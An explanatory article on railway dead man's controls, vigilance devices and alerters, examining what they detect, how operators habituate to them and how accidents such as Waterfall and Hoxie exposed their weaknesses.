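# Dead man's switches, vigilance devices and operator habituation

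## What these devices are and what they are meant to detect

A dead man's switch is a control that stops a machine when its operator stops responding. Railways have used it for more than a century, in two main forms. A dead man's control is a handle, pedal or switch that the driver must hold for the train to run. A vigilance device is a timer that applies the brakes unless the driver responds at intervals. Similar devices are used elsewhere when one person is in charge of something dangerous. On a walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States, the blades must stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle, and on many small boats the engine cuts out if the helmsman goes overboard and pulls a cord free. Software that waits for a person to approve each action of an AI system is similar, because there too a repeated human response counts as supervision.

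In the spring of 2013, a dead man's pedal worked as intended on a Swiss train from Bern to Zurich, according to The Local's *Driver of Bern-Zurich train passes out* (2013). The driver lost consciousness and released the pedal, which has to be pressed continuously, and the emergency system stopped the train at Olten station without incident. Another driver took over, and the train ran 15 minutes late. A few weeks earlier, a trolley bus driver in Basel had also passed out. The bus zigzagged through an intersection and hit a parked car before a passenger managed to apply the brake.

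### From the held handle to the timer

On a steam locomotive, the driver worked alongside a fireman, who could nearly always stop the train if the driver could not. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* explains that electric traction needed no fireman, so from the end of the nineteenth century the driver could work alone in the cab. For this reason, London's Metropolitan District Railway put a dead man's switch on two of its trains in 1903. By 1908, lone drivers were standard practice on the London Underground.

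The Interborough company, which opened New York's subway in 1904, built the same idea into its controllers. According to the company's book on the line, *The New York Subway*, the motorman was "compelled to keep his hand upon" the controller while the train was moving; otherwise the power went off and the brakes came on. The company presented this as a recent invention that no other railway had yet put into service, which is doubtful given the London trains of the year before. In August 1904, Scientific American's *The New York Subway Instruction Car* described the car in which the company trained its motormen and listed the safeguards they had to learn. One was the handle, and another was a separate mechanism that tripped the brake if a motorman missed or ignored a stop signal. So from the beginning the engineers used separate devices for a driver who let go and one who held on but failed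 to stop.

Early dead man's handles took little effort to hold down. A 1912 poster drew attention to a flat knob on top of the controller handle, which How It Works describes as resting on a spring so weak that the driver's hand easily held it down in normal driving. In the United States, the Birney streetcar of 1916, a small tram for a single operator, had a dead man's switch to answer critics who asked what would happen if the operator fell ill. Its buyers called it the "safety car". Unions still opposed one-person operation. They had a point beyond illness, since a second person in the cab can also notice a missed signal or ask why the train is not slowing down, which a dead man's switch cannot do.

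Anything heavy enough can keep a held control down. At Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, the body of a driver who had died at the controls did so. Timers address this problem by requiring periodic changes in pressure. On a train with Sifa, the German vigilance device, the driver must briefly release the pedal or button about every half minute. Later designs spared busy drivers this extra task by letting ordinary use of the controls restart the timer.

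### Four kinds of device

It is convenient to sort the railway equipment by what goes in and what comes out.

- With a held control, continuous pressure goes in, and when the pressure ends the power goes off and the brakes come on.
- With a timed check, a press or a brief release goes in at least once per interval, and if the interval runs out the driver gets a warning and then the brakes.
- With a check that ordinary activity resets, any of several control movements goes in, each one restarts the timer, and a long enough spell without any of them leads to the same warning and the same brakes.
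- With a warning that the driver must cancel, something on the track ahead sets off a light or sound in the cab, the driver's cancellation goes in, and the brakes come on if it does not arrive in time.

Freight locomotives in New South Wales in the 1990s had a plain timed check. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) describes a button that a crew member had to press at least once every 60 seconds. If nobody did, a light flashed, then a bell rang, and then the brakes came on automatically. The vigilance device in Indian locomotives is of the third kind. Its timer restarts when the driver changes speed, brakes, sounds the horn or presses a special button, according to Asianet News' *ಲೋಕೋಪೈಲಟ್ ನಿದ್ದೆ ಮಾಡಿದ್ರೆ ರೈಲು ಸಿಸ್ಟಮ್ ಹೇಗೆ ಅಲರ್ಟ್ ಆಗುತ್ತೆ?*. North American railways call their version an alerter. Britain's Automatic Warning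 System (AWS) is the best-known example of a warning that must be cancelled. It sounds in the cab as the train approaches a signal that is not clear, and it brakes the train unless the driver presses a button.

Unlike the other devices, the AWS gives the driver some information about the line ahead, whereas a vigilance timer simply prompts by the clock. A driver who cancels an AWS warning has therefore nominally been told about a signal. Drivers respond to both devices in much the same way, by pressing a button or pedal. This is called acknowledgement or, on a timed device, also a reset.

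### What a device might detect

People describe all this equipment as checking that the driver is "alert" or "in control", but those words cover at least six different states. The states can be roughly ordered so that each one normally requires those before it but doesn't guarantee the next.

| State | What it means in a cab | A driver who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Someone is in the driving position | has left the cab |
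| Ability to move | The driver's body can work the controls | has collapsed in the seat |
| Wakefulness | The driver is not asleep | is asleep, though a hand or foot may still move |
| Attention | The driver is looking and listening for what matters to the train | is awake and thinking about something else |
| Understanding | The driver knows where the train is and what the last signal required | saw a signal and took it for the one on the next track |
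| Sound judgement | The driver picks an action that fits the situation | understood the signal and braked too late, expecting to have room |

The early devices were meant to detect a driver who had become incapacitated. A newspaper item in Papers Past (1931), New Zealand's archive of digitised newspapers, describes the dead man's handle as a guard against the "illness or sudden death of a driver". It does not mention drivers who are well and awake but inattentive.

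Yet inattentive drivers on British railways pass far more stop signals without permission than those who are incapacitated or asleep. Niki Mok, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that driver alertness and attention factors caused 49% of these incidents, known as signals passed at danger (SPADs), and that a further 4% involved drivers who were incapacitated or asleep. Leach (2024), in *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices*, gives the same 49%. Both figures probably come from one study. Leach is head of human factors at the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), whose research Mok cites, and he dates the study to 2018, while Mok cites a 2021 publication.

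The gap between 49 and 4 reflects only the incidents that existing equipment didn't prevent, not how often drivers fall ill or lose concentration. If a dead man's control stops a train before it reaches the signal, no SPAD occurs and the driver's collapse isn't counted. The figures also put alertness and attention, which are two rungs of the ladder, into a single category.

The upper rungs become more important as the machine does more of the work. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe a job of long monotony with bursts of high activity. They argue that automation can make this worse because it moves the driver from handling the train to watching a system handle it. They distinguish fatigue and inattention from "out-of-the-loop" problems, in which operators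 lose track of what the automated system is doing or stop understanding it. Operators may have these problems even when they are wide awake and watching the display.

Wakefulness is less of an on-off state than the table suggests. A microsleep is an episode of sleep lasting seconds, often without the sleeper noticing. In *Automatically Detected Microsleep Episodes in the Fitness-to-Drive Assessment*, Skorucak, Hertig-Godeschalk and colleagues (2020) count episodes of 1 to 15 seconds as microsleeps and note that the field has no standard definition. They analysed electrode recordings of brain activity from 18 healthy young adults who, after a night without sleep, spent up to an hour in a simple road-driving simulator. The median microsleep lasted 3.4 seconds, and the median participant had the first one after little more than a minute. Standard clinical scoring, which classifies sleep in blocks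 of 30 seconds, found no sleep in 11 of the 18.

The participants were not train drivers and their task was duller than most driving, so the rates will not apply to a railway. The durations are more useful. A train at 120 km/h covers about 113 metres in 3.4 seconds, and an episode of that length fits between two prompts of a one-minute timer. A driver could in principle be awake for every prompt and fall asleep several times in between.

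Researchers also disagree on the outward signs of a microsleep. Skorucak and colleagues require the eyelids to be at least 80% closed, whereas *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon*, a review of the sleep literature, says closed eyes and a nodding head may or may not accompany one. The driver's own account is not much help either. Leach, in *High-tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers*, writes that motorists who drift off for a couple of seconds will be "none the wiser". He considers rail accidents from microsleeps rare, and gives the example of the tram that derailed at Sandilands in Croydon in 2016, killing seven people.

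### Silence stops the train, a response lets it continue

All four kinds of device stop the train if the expected response does not come, and otherwise let it carry on. Engineers call this fail-safe, meaning that an anticipated failure leaves the machine in its safer condition. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, uses the term for a "pilot valve", a held control that applies the brakes when the driver puts no pressure on it. The train should stop in case of doubt because a needless stop delays it by some minutes, while a train running on with nobody in control can kill people.

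These devices can respond to a driver's inactivity only if they register it. In one accident, a train rolled into a buffer stop at low speed after about 25 seconds without any input from the driver. The ATSB found no recorded change in the state of the pilot valve until the impact, so the valve had not registered that the driver had stopped driving.

Acknowledging a vigilance alert only holds off the brakes for a while; it does not slow the train or commit the driver to slowing it. On 2 March 2024, at about 4.25 in the morning, two iron ore trains were queuing to unload near Port Hedland in Western Australia. The front train moved up, and the driver of the second followed, intending to stop 200 metres behind it. Over the next six minutes, the ATSB (2024) reports, that driver acknowledged four audible alerts, which was all the system required, but never braked or eased the throttle. The second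 train reached 12 km/h and ran into the back of the first. The driver was unhurt.

### Three things that people call habituation

When a driver acknowledges a device but does nothing about the danger, the usual explanation is that the driver had "habituated" to the device. The word covers three things with different causes.

In psychology, habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Habituation to pain*, a review of laboratory work, quotes the 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, which excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. The Encyclopedia of Psychopharmacology's *Habituation* entry gives a test for telling these apart: if the person still responds to a different stimulus, the cause was habituation. A driver who was startled by the buzzer in the first week and barely reacts to it in the second year fits the description. If the driver's pressing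 faded in the same way, a timed device would detect it and stop the train. But the startle can fade unnoticed while the driver keeps pressing.

An automatic response is a practised action performed quickly and without thinking about what prompted it. Haworth and colleagues wrote their study after a 1997 collision in New South Wales in which a crew passed signals at danger and kept acknowledging the vigilance system until the crash was inevitable. They concluded that crews could operate the system "in a largely automatic manner", without conscious attention. A small experiment is consistent with this. In *Detecting cognitive underload in train driving*, fifteen train drivers did a long version of a standard attention test, pressing a key for almost every item but holding back for a rare one. At times they entered what the researchers call an automatic response mode, in which they tended to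 respond faster. Their responses did not weaken, so a prompt press is poor evidence that a driver is paying attention. However, the study was exploratory, and a laboratory test differs from operating a pedal in a cab.

The third is a deliberate minimum response, in which the driver hears the buzzer, recognises it, and does the least that will silence it. This is not necessarily a lapse. A driver braking for a busy station may tap the pedal because the station needs more attention than the timer. But a driver who is bored or irritated by repeated buzzing will tap it in the same way, and the device receives the same signal from both. The three also need different remedies. A new sound might revive a weakened response, but it would probably do little for a driver who presses from practice once the sound had become familiar, and nothing for one who only wants the noise to stop.

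## Controls that must be held down

The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), which covers trains on the corporation's lines in New South Wales, describes how a held control typically works. The driver keeps a spring-loaded pedal or handle in a set position. If the driver lets go, the spring pushes the control out of position, and a valve lets the air out of the brake pipe that runs the length of the train. As the pressure falls, the brakes come on, and at a preset level a separate switch cuts power to the motors.

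Some designs allow a short delay before the valve opens, so that a driver can change hands or shift a foot without stopping the train. Others brake at once. To get the train moving again under ARTC's rules, the driver must apply the brake or turn the power off before resetting the pedal.

### Why a broken wire stops the train

In a train's air brake, pressure in the brake pipe keeps the brakes off and losing that pressure puts them on, so a burst hose stops the train just as an open valve does. Engineers usually wire the dead man's control on the same principle. While the driver holds the pedal down, a switch stays closed and current flows to an electromagnet that keeps the emergency valve shut against a spring. When the driver's foot comes off, the current stops and the spring opens the valve. The current also stops if a wire breaks, a plug works loose or the battery fails, and the train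 brakes then too.

An engineer could build the circuit the other way round, so that releasing the pedal sent a current to apply the brakes. If a wire then broke, the train would keep running without protection, and the fault might go unnoticed until a driver collapsed. ARTC requires an emergency brake application if the system stops working while the train is moving at more than 10 km/h, whether the cause is a technical fault or something the driver has done.

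The device can still fail if damaged insulation lets two wires touch, because current may then bypass the switch and hold the valve shut regardless of the pedal's position. This is one reason to test the device before a run.

### Force without a driver

The larger problem is that a weight can hold the control down in place of the driver. The system responds to every loss of current as an emergency, but any sufficient force on the control keeps the current flowing, even if no driver is present.

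Many trains have two held controls, usually a pedal and a handle, and the brakes come on only when the driver has released both. This lets the driver rest a hand or a foot on a long journey. It also means one stuck control is enough to keep the train going.

ARTC tells designers that, "so far as is practicable", the control must detect an incapacitated driver and be impossible to defeat on purpose or by accident. It is more definite about coasting with the direction lever in neutral, which could sometimes let a driver get round the dead man's control. The standard requires the train's control system to prevent this.

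### The Waterfall accident

At 6.24 on the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara electric train left Sydney's Central station for Port Kembla, with a driver at the front and a guard in the rear cab. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* reconstructs what happened after the train left Waterfall station, shortly before 7.13, with 47 passengers on board. The driver pulled away normally, but just beyond the platform the power went up to maximum and stayed there. A driver would normally have shut off the power, let the train coast downhill, and braked for a left-hand curve with a limit of 60 km/h. This train entered the curve at about 117 km/h, about 7 km/h above the speed at which it would overturn. It rolled onto its side and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died, and everyone else on board was hurt.

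The train carried two data loggers, but the railway had not yet switched them on, so the investigators had to work from signal records and computer simulations. The post-mortem found that one of the driver's coronary arteries was up to 90% blocked, and there was so little blood around his body that his heart may have stopped before the impact. The investigators considered it "highly probable" that he was incapacitated and said that his heart was "possibly" the reason. A separate judicial inquiry, led by Peter McInerney, went further and found in its interim report of January 2004 that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

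The ministry's investigators also seriously considered whether the driver had fallen asleep. He had just returned from five weeks' leave to a shift that began at 1.12 in the morning. He had overrun his stopping mark by 22 metres at Heathcote, the station before Waterfall, and by 15 metres at Waterfall itself. The day before, the overruns were 3 metres and zero. A sleeping driver's leg can rest on the pedal as heavily as an unconscious driver's, so the cause makes little difference to how the pedal responds.

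The Tangara's pedal was already an improvement on a plain held switch, because the driver had to keep it in a middle position and pressing too lightly or too hard triggered the emergency brakes. He could use a twist grip on the power handle instead, though the investigators thought he was probably using the pedal.

They measured the forces on this train's pedal and on five others. Setting the pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 or 10 kilograms. Once set, it stayed in position until the force dropped to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The specification had no minimum for this release force. A driver therefore had to push firmly to set the pedal, but a leg pressing about half as hard could hold it there.

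The investigators then asked three police officers of the driver's height and weight to slump at the controls of a simulator, and repeated some of the trials in the rear cab of a moving train. A person weighing more than 110 kg, with both feet well forward on the pedal, held it in position by the weight of the legs alone. Someone as heavy as the driver could hold the pedal with one foot, with legs crossed and the seat moved back. Jamming a knee under the desk or a foot under the cab heater also kept the pedal in position. The twist grip sometimes stayed in position, but the investigators could not reproduce this reliably.

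The volunteers were only pretending to be unconscious, and a truly limp body might slide off the seat or settle differently. Still, the driver weighed about 118 kg, and tests after the accident showed that the components of his dead man's system worked correctly. The investigators concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal set. If so, his legs pressed the pedal with a force in the range it was built to accept, and the brakes stayed off.

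### Fourteen years of warnings

The railway had known about the weakness since the Tangara entered service in 1988. That November, an instructor at the State Rail Authority told its project manager that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring", and that jamming his feet under the heater did the same. The manufacturer, Goninan, replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect. In March 1991 it conceded that a driver could in theory do it, but only if he weighed more than 115 kg. Ten years later, a doctor appointed by the railway weighed the driver of the Waterfall train at 116 kg and passed him fit for duty.

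According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet that covered the hearings, an expert named Anderson also testified at the accident inquiry. The railway had retained him in 1992 to examine the brakes of a similar train. He said he had warned then about the weight of an incapacitated driver's leg, and had repeated the warning about the Tangara in 1994 and 1999, when he recommended adding a vigilance device. A rail steering committee dismissed the idea, insisting that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The trials in the moving train are evidence against that claim.

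Maintenance was also unlikely to expose the problem. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, an engineer tested the pedal every 90 days by pressing it with a foot until an indicator lit up. This could show that the pedal would set, but not that it would release with a limp leg resting on it. Five days after the accident, another driver reported that he could override the system by wedging his foot under the heater, and the railway treated this discovery as new in its internal documents.

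The manufacturer's lawyers argued that nobody can design a dead man's pedal without limitations, and that the railway's specification had not asked for one. The first point has some force, because a light driver must be able to hold the pedal comfortably for hours, while a heavy driver's resting legs must not be able to hold it at all, and there may be no setting that meets both requirements. But this is a reason to add a different kind of check, which the railway had considered several times but had not introduced.

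### Flags, bags and elastic bands

Some drivers defeated the pedal deliberately. Every cab carried red flags on wooden sticks, and drivers told the investigators that colleagues wedged one between the desk and the pedal to lock it in its middle position. Marks under the desk in the rear cab of the Waterfall train matched a flag stick. The investigators found similar wear in all 29 of the other Tangara cars they sampled at random. In eight of them, somebody had also stuck a gum-like substance in the footwell, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Drivers described using elastic bands and heavy bags to hold the twist grip.

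It is impossible to tell from the marks how many drivers did this or how often. Maintenance staff may have made some of them, and the investigators found no evidence that the driver at Waterfall ever used a wedge. The most likely motive is discomfort. Drivers had complained of injuries like repetitive strain. The only improvement the investigators could find in the years before the accident was a change in the direction the grip twisted, made for occupational health reasons. Drivers who find a safety device painful have a reason to defeat it whenever they drive. People have since hung weights on the steering wheels of partly automated cars to defeat a similar sensor.

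After two trains collided near Hinton, Alberta, on 8 February 1986, the Canadian government appointed René Foisy to investigate. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) examined railway practices in general as well as the causes of the crash. It concluded that the freight engineer's medical condition had possibly contributed to his failure to control his train, and it found serious deficiencies in how his employer, Canadian National, had monitored that condition. According to later summaries, crews also frequently ignored safety rules, including those on the dead man's pedal. The Waterfall investigators likewise found that medical standards were inadequate. A railway has less protection than it appears to have if it relies on the pedal and the medical checks to make up for each other's weaknesses.

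### The guard, and what changed afterwards

The other safeguard at Waterfall was the guard. He could have called the driver on the intercom, signalled to him by bell or applied the emergency brake himself, but he did none of these. He said he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

Speed alone was a poor warning on that stretch of line. In the week up to the accident, 77 of 209 trains averaged more than the speed limits allowed there. The guard knew the driver as a careful man. The railway had never trained guards to recognise a runaway train, and the drivers' higher standing discouraged some guards from challenging them. The guard was also probably very tired. His lawyers argued that he had been in a microsleep, but he denied having slept.

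According to Railway Gazette, McInerney still held that the guard should have noticed and braked. Unions had argued for a second person on the early one-man streetcars, but that argument is weaker when the second person sits at the far end of an 81-metre train with no speed warning and no clear duty to watch the driver.

The Tangara had no vigilance device. According to calculations in a study for McInerney's inquiry, a device of the kind already fitted to some other Sydney trains would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. The train overturned about 70 seconds after the move to full power, and only devices that responded to the train's speed and the driver's use of the controls could apply the brakes less than a minute after the driver's last input. For this reason the ministry's investigators did not regard a timer as a complete substitute for a dead man's control, although a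 timer such as the one in Sifa does detect a foot that never moves.

Railway Gazette reports that RailCorp, the Sydney rail operator, dismissed two senior managers after the interim report. The ministry's investigators recommended fixing the pedal so that it works for drivers over 110 kg, and making sure nothing kept in a cab could hold it down. They also called for medical examinations to detect conditions likely to incapacitate a driver later, and for research into tamper-proof ways of monitoring alertness. Sydney's trains have since received vigilance devices and working data loggers. The government's response to McInerney's final report took much longer to carry out. Regulators published quarterly progress reports from 2005 to 2020, according to ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator.

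### The three-position switch on industrial robots

Robot makers use a hand-held switch with a middle position like the Tangara's. To program an industrial robot, a technician may have to stand within reach of its arm, holding a control box called a teach pendant. The pendant's grip has a three-position enabling switch. When the technician releases it, the robot cannot move. A light squeeze brings the switch to its middle position and allows movement, and a hard squeeze pushes it past the middle and stops the robot.

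The third position is there because frightened people do not reliably let go. Someone hit or pinned by the arm may clench a fist, and with an ordinary held switch, this would keep the robot moving. The switch passes back through its middle position as the fist relaxes, so designers build the contacts to keep the robot disabled until the technician has released the switch completely and squeezed it again.

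This prevents accidents caused by a panicked grip. It also makes crude tampering harder, because a tight clamp or a heavy weight tends to push the switch all the way in. However, anything that applies a moderate force will still defeat the switch. The flag sticks in Sydney held a three-position pedal in the required position, and at Waterfall the driver's legs probably did the same by chance.

The switch probably suits a hand better than a foot. Gripping takes muscle, so a technician who faints usually lets go and the robot stops. A seated driver's leg still weighs on a pedal after the muscles go slack. The technician also holds the switch for a fairly short task, while a train driver may have to hold a pedal for most of a shift, so the technician is less tempted to wedge the control in place. Correct pressure on either control doesn't show that the person is paying attention. A technician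 can hold the switch in the middle position while looking at the wrong part of the robot, or press a button that sends the arm the wrong way.

### Mowers and boats

A simple held control works well on machines where the main danger comes from the operator leaving the controls. On a walk-behind mower, the user squeezes a lever along the handle while mowing, and a cable connects the lever to the engine switch or the blade clutch. The person most likely to be cut is a user who reaches underneath to clear wet grass, but doing so normally means releasing the lever, which stops the blade. A user who falls unconscious will almost certainly release it too, so the device does not need to measure alertness.

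Unlike a control that must be held down, the kill cord on a small boat responds to the helmsman's distance from the controls. It ties the helmsman to a switch that stops the engine if they fall overboard, so the boat doesn't run over them or carry on with nobody steering. But if the helmsman collapses in the seat, the cord doesn't trip the switch and the boat keeps going. Some people also clip the cord to the boat instead of to themselves because it is more convenient, and boaters have died or lost limbs as a result.

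Mower users also test their device without meaning to each time they let go of the handle, which they do many times in an afternoon. If the blades kept turning, they would notice the first time. Train drivers regularly release the pedal too, and in the daily test they confirm that this applies the brakes. But ordinary use doesn't test the most important case, an unconscious driver whose legs are still resting on the pedal. Investigators tested this case properly on the Tangara only after seven people had died.

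## Checks that run on a timer

The weight of a resting leg can hold a pedal down for as long as the train keeps moving, but it cannot produce the periodic movements that a timed device requires.

### One cycle of Sifa

The German device is called Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or "safety driving circuit". In the common version, the driver holds down a pedal or button. After 30 seconds a lamp lights up in the cab. If the driver still has not released the control, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and at 35 seconds the train brakes to a stop. Briefly releasing the control before then cancels any warning and restarts the count. The brakes also come on if the control stays up for more than 5 seconds.

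Sifa therefore combines a dead man's control with a timer. If a driver collapses and their foot comes off the pedal, the train brakes after 5 seconds. If the foot stays on, as it probably did at Waterfall, the train brakes within 35 seconds.

At 160 km/h a train covers about 44 metres a second, so it travels about 1,560 metres between the driver's last release and the start of braking. The lamp and horn warnings take up only the last 220 metres or so, and the braking distance is additional. On German main lines, the signal that warns of a stop signal normally stands 1,000 metres before it. A driver who lost consciousness just after a release could pass both signals before Sifa gave any warning. Railways rely on separate equipment at the signals to brake the train in that case. Sifa is meant only to stop a train that would otherwise run on with nobody driving it.

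Because the interval is fixed, a driver has to release the control more than 100 times an hour, whether the train is at full speed or crawling through a yard. Another version of Sifa also takes account of the distance covered since the last release. The driver doesn't have to wait for the lamp in either version. Someone who lifts a foot every 20 seconds will never see it light up, and those releases show only that a leg has moved, because they are not responses to anything. Researchers have recorded drivers' brain activity to find out whether the rhythm can continue into sleep, and the East German railway tried to break the rhythm with prompts at random times.

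### Two-thirds of a mile

The American rule for freight locomotives shortens the interval as the train goes faster. The rule is 49 CFR 229.140, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, and it sets the alerter's timer by a formula:

interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

At 60 mph this gives 40 seconds, and at 45 mph about 53. Because an hour has 3,600 seconds, a train running at the speed in the formula always covers 2400/3600 of a mile in each interval, which is two-thirds of a mile, or about 1,070 metres.

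The rule allows the timer to be up to 10 seconds out in either direction. At 60 mph it may run for 30 to 50 seconds, during which the train covers between half and five-sixths of a mile. At very low speeds the formula would give absurdly long intervals, such as eight minutes at 5 mph, so below 20 mph the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds.

The rule uses the term "track speed", which railway workers also use for the highest speed allowed on a stretch of line. If an alerter used that limit, a slower train would cover less than two-thirds of a mile per interval. In its 2015 advisory *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action*, the Federal Railroad Administration, which enforces the rule, applies the formula to the train's actual speed.

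The alarm gives the driver more time before the brakes come on. Locomotives that entered service after June 2013 must also show a light at least five seconds before the sound. The length of the alarm varies. One locomotive alerter that investigators examined after a collision showed lights for 10 seconds, then added an increasingly insistent sound for another 10 seconds, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016).

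The table adds up the distances for a 20-second alarm that starts when the timer runs out. Distances for the last stage are based on brakes that slow the train by half a mile per hour every second. This is only an illustration, and a heavy train on a downhill stretch may need much longer to stop.

| Speed | Timer | Distance on the timer | Distance during the alarm | Distance under braking | Total |
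|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 120 s | 0.67 mile | 0.11 mile | 0.11 mile | 0.9 mile |
| 45 mph | 53 s | 0.67 mile | 0.25 mile | 0.56 mile | 1.5 miles |
| 60 mph | 40 s | 0.67 mile | 0.33 mile | 1.00 mile | 2.0 miles |
| 70 mph | 34 s | 0.67 mile | 0.39 mile | 1.36 miles | 2.4 miles |

If a driver collapses just after touching a control at 60 mph, the train will travel two more miles before it stops. Halving the interval would shorten that distance by only a third of a mile, and a driver with no other reason to touch the controls would have to respond 180 times an hour instead of 90.

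Even so, a timer can help when a crew does nothing for several minutes. At Anding, Mississippi, in July 2005, a freight train passed a stop signal at about 4.15 in the morning and hit another train head-on about a quarter of a mile further on. All four crew members died. The train had no alerter. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out that an alerter would have gone off four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed the previous signal. After an earlier accident, the board had concluded that a driver could cancel an alarm by reflex while asleep. It thought a driver was unlikely to do so four or five times in a row without becoming more aware.

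The board's recommendations after Anding and other collisions led to the current rule, which requires alerters on freight locomotives that run at more than 25 mph. It has applied to new locomotives since June 2013 and to older ones since January 2017. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that, over twenty years, the alerter requirement would cost about $4.5 million in present value and save about $2.3 million by reducing accidents. Both figures are small partly because most freight locomotives already had alerters.

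### Letting the driver's work reset the timer

Besides a reset button, the American rule lists six ordinary actions that restart the alerter's timer:

- moving the throttle
- moving the handle of the dynamic brake, which slows the train with its own motors
- moving the handle of the automatic brake, which works the brakes along the whole train
- pressing down the handle of the independent brake, which releases the locomotive's own brakes while the rest of the train keeps braking
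- moving the horn handle
- moving the bell switch

At least three of these must work as resets at any given time.

Such resets spare busy drivers needless alarms. A driver taking a long train down a winding grade may touch the brake or throttle every few seconds. This already shows that the driver is responding, so an alarm would add nothing and might distract the driver at a bad moment. On a long straight stretch with the throttle in one position, the same driver touches nothing and the alarms begin. The alarms therefore come mostly on dull stretches, when the driver is also more likely to be drowsy. The common version of Sifa prompts the driver equally often in both situations.

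The drawback is that moving the throttle every half minute doesn't show that a driver can hear an alarm or would respond to one. A wrong movement, such as opening the throttle on the way to a red signal, also resets the timer just as a correct one would, giving the driver a full new interval before the device acts.

The Federal Railroad Administration also argued that alerters should accept several kinds of reset because these require "differentiated cognitive actions", which helps to prevent drivers from repeating one reset as a reflex. This is true of a driver who is already using several controls. But the rule only requires the alerter to accept different resets, not the driver to vary them. Having more ways to reset the timer makes the check easier to satisfy, and a driver with a hand on the button can still press it at every alarm for the whole trip.

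Designers can at least make it harder to fake a button press. Siemens Mobility's manual for its alerter, *Q2517-XX Alerter System* (2005), describes a circuit that monitors the reset button for repetitive signals from a mechanical or electrical source. If the circuit detects any, it disables that input, and the driver has to use the others. The alerter also stays on its shortest interval until somebody has acknowledged one alarm, so that a train whose brakes release with nobody aboard will soon be stopped. These features make it likely that a person pressed the button, but they don't support the manual's claim that the alerter assures that the operator is attentive "at all times".

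### The horn at Hoxie

An activity reset is evidence about the driver only if the driver caused the activity. On 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train was approaching Hoxie, Arkansas, where two main tracks become one. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* states that the train passed a flashing yellow signal, a steady yellow and a red without stopping. At 2.28 a.m. it hit a northbound train head-on at 45 mph. The southbound train's driver and conductor died, and the two crew members on the other train were seriously injured. A chemical fire forced about 500 people to leave their homes.

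American trains sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one before they reach a road crossing. On this locomotive, a horn sequencer could sound the pattern automatically. According to the trade magazine ISHN, one push on a foot pedal started the sequencer, and it repeated the pattern until somebody pushed the pedal again. The horn was also one of the controls that reset the alerter. When the manufacturer built the locomotive more than twenty years earlier, it wired the sequencer so that every blast restarted the alerter's timer, including the automatic ones. Each repetition of the pattern therefore reset the alerter four times, with no further action by the driver.

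The collision destroyed the data recorder in the leading locomotive, but the one in the second locomotive survived. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the driver started the horn sequencer 4 minutes and 53 seconds before the collision, and the horn sounded for 4 minutes and 6 seconds. During that time he changed the throttle once. He took no action after passing the steady yellow signal, which required him to be ready to stop at the next one.

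The agency counted two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded if the horn had not kept resetting it. KTLO's *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash* reports that the NTSB counted at least three. The count depends on the train's speed at each point and on when the throttle change would have restarted the timer, so a small disagreement is not surprising.

The collision came too soon after the horn stopped for an alarm to sound. The agency gives the interval as 44 seconds, although the times it reports are 47 seconds apart. Both are shorter than the 53 seconds the timer would have run at 45 mph.

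Inspectors from the Federal Railroad Administration and Union Pacific found no issues with the locomotives and cars, according to the agency's accident report. When the agency later tested another locomotive of the same series, it confirmed that each automatic blast reset the timer. There were 40 such locomotives, and on each one a single push on another pedal could silence a working alerter indefinitely. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said in 2015 that the alerters had responded to automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

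### Was the crew asleep, and would an alarm have helped?

The NTSB concluded that both men had fallen asleep. Its report, *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, attributes this to the driver's poorly treated sleep apnoea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep), the conductor's irregular schedule and the time of night. The report lists the horn sequencer as a contributing cause because the sequencer "negated" the alerter. Hart (2017), in *Fatigue*, adds that a doctor had diagnosed the driver's apnoea as moderate, that the railroad did not require the driver to report it, and that the driver had no breathing machine with him.

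The Federal Railroad Administration reached a different conclusion in its accident report, rating fatigue as "not probable" for both men. The agency runs each employee's work history over the previous ten days through a computer model, and uses default settings when the employee provides no information about sleep. Neither man could provide any, and a default night's sleep would make no allowance for apnoea, so the board's conclusion is more convincing.

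The sequencer stopped less than a minute before the collision, shortly after the train had gone over a crossing, and stopping it took a second push on the pedal. If the driver pushed it deliberately, he was awake enough to know that the train had passed the crossing. He may have woken briefly, or pressed the pedal out of habit without noticing much else. The record does not show which happened, but it does show that a driver can make a correct, well-timed movement on a train that is about to pass a red signal.

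Earlier, as the train approached Hoxie, the crew of a work train had watched it go by, and their conductor had radioed that it looked in order. The crew of a passing train would normally reply to this kind of check, but nobody did.

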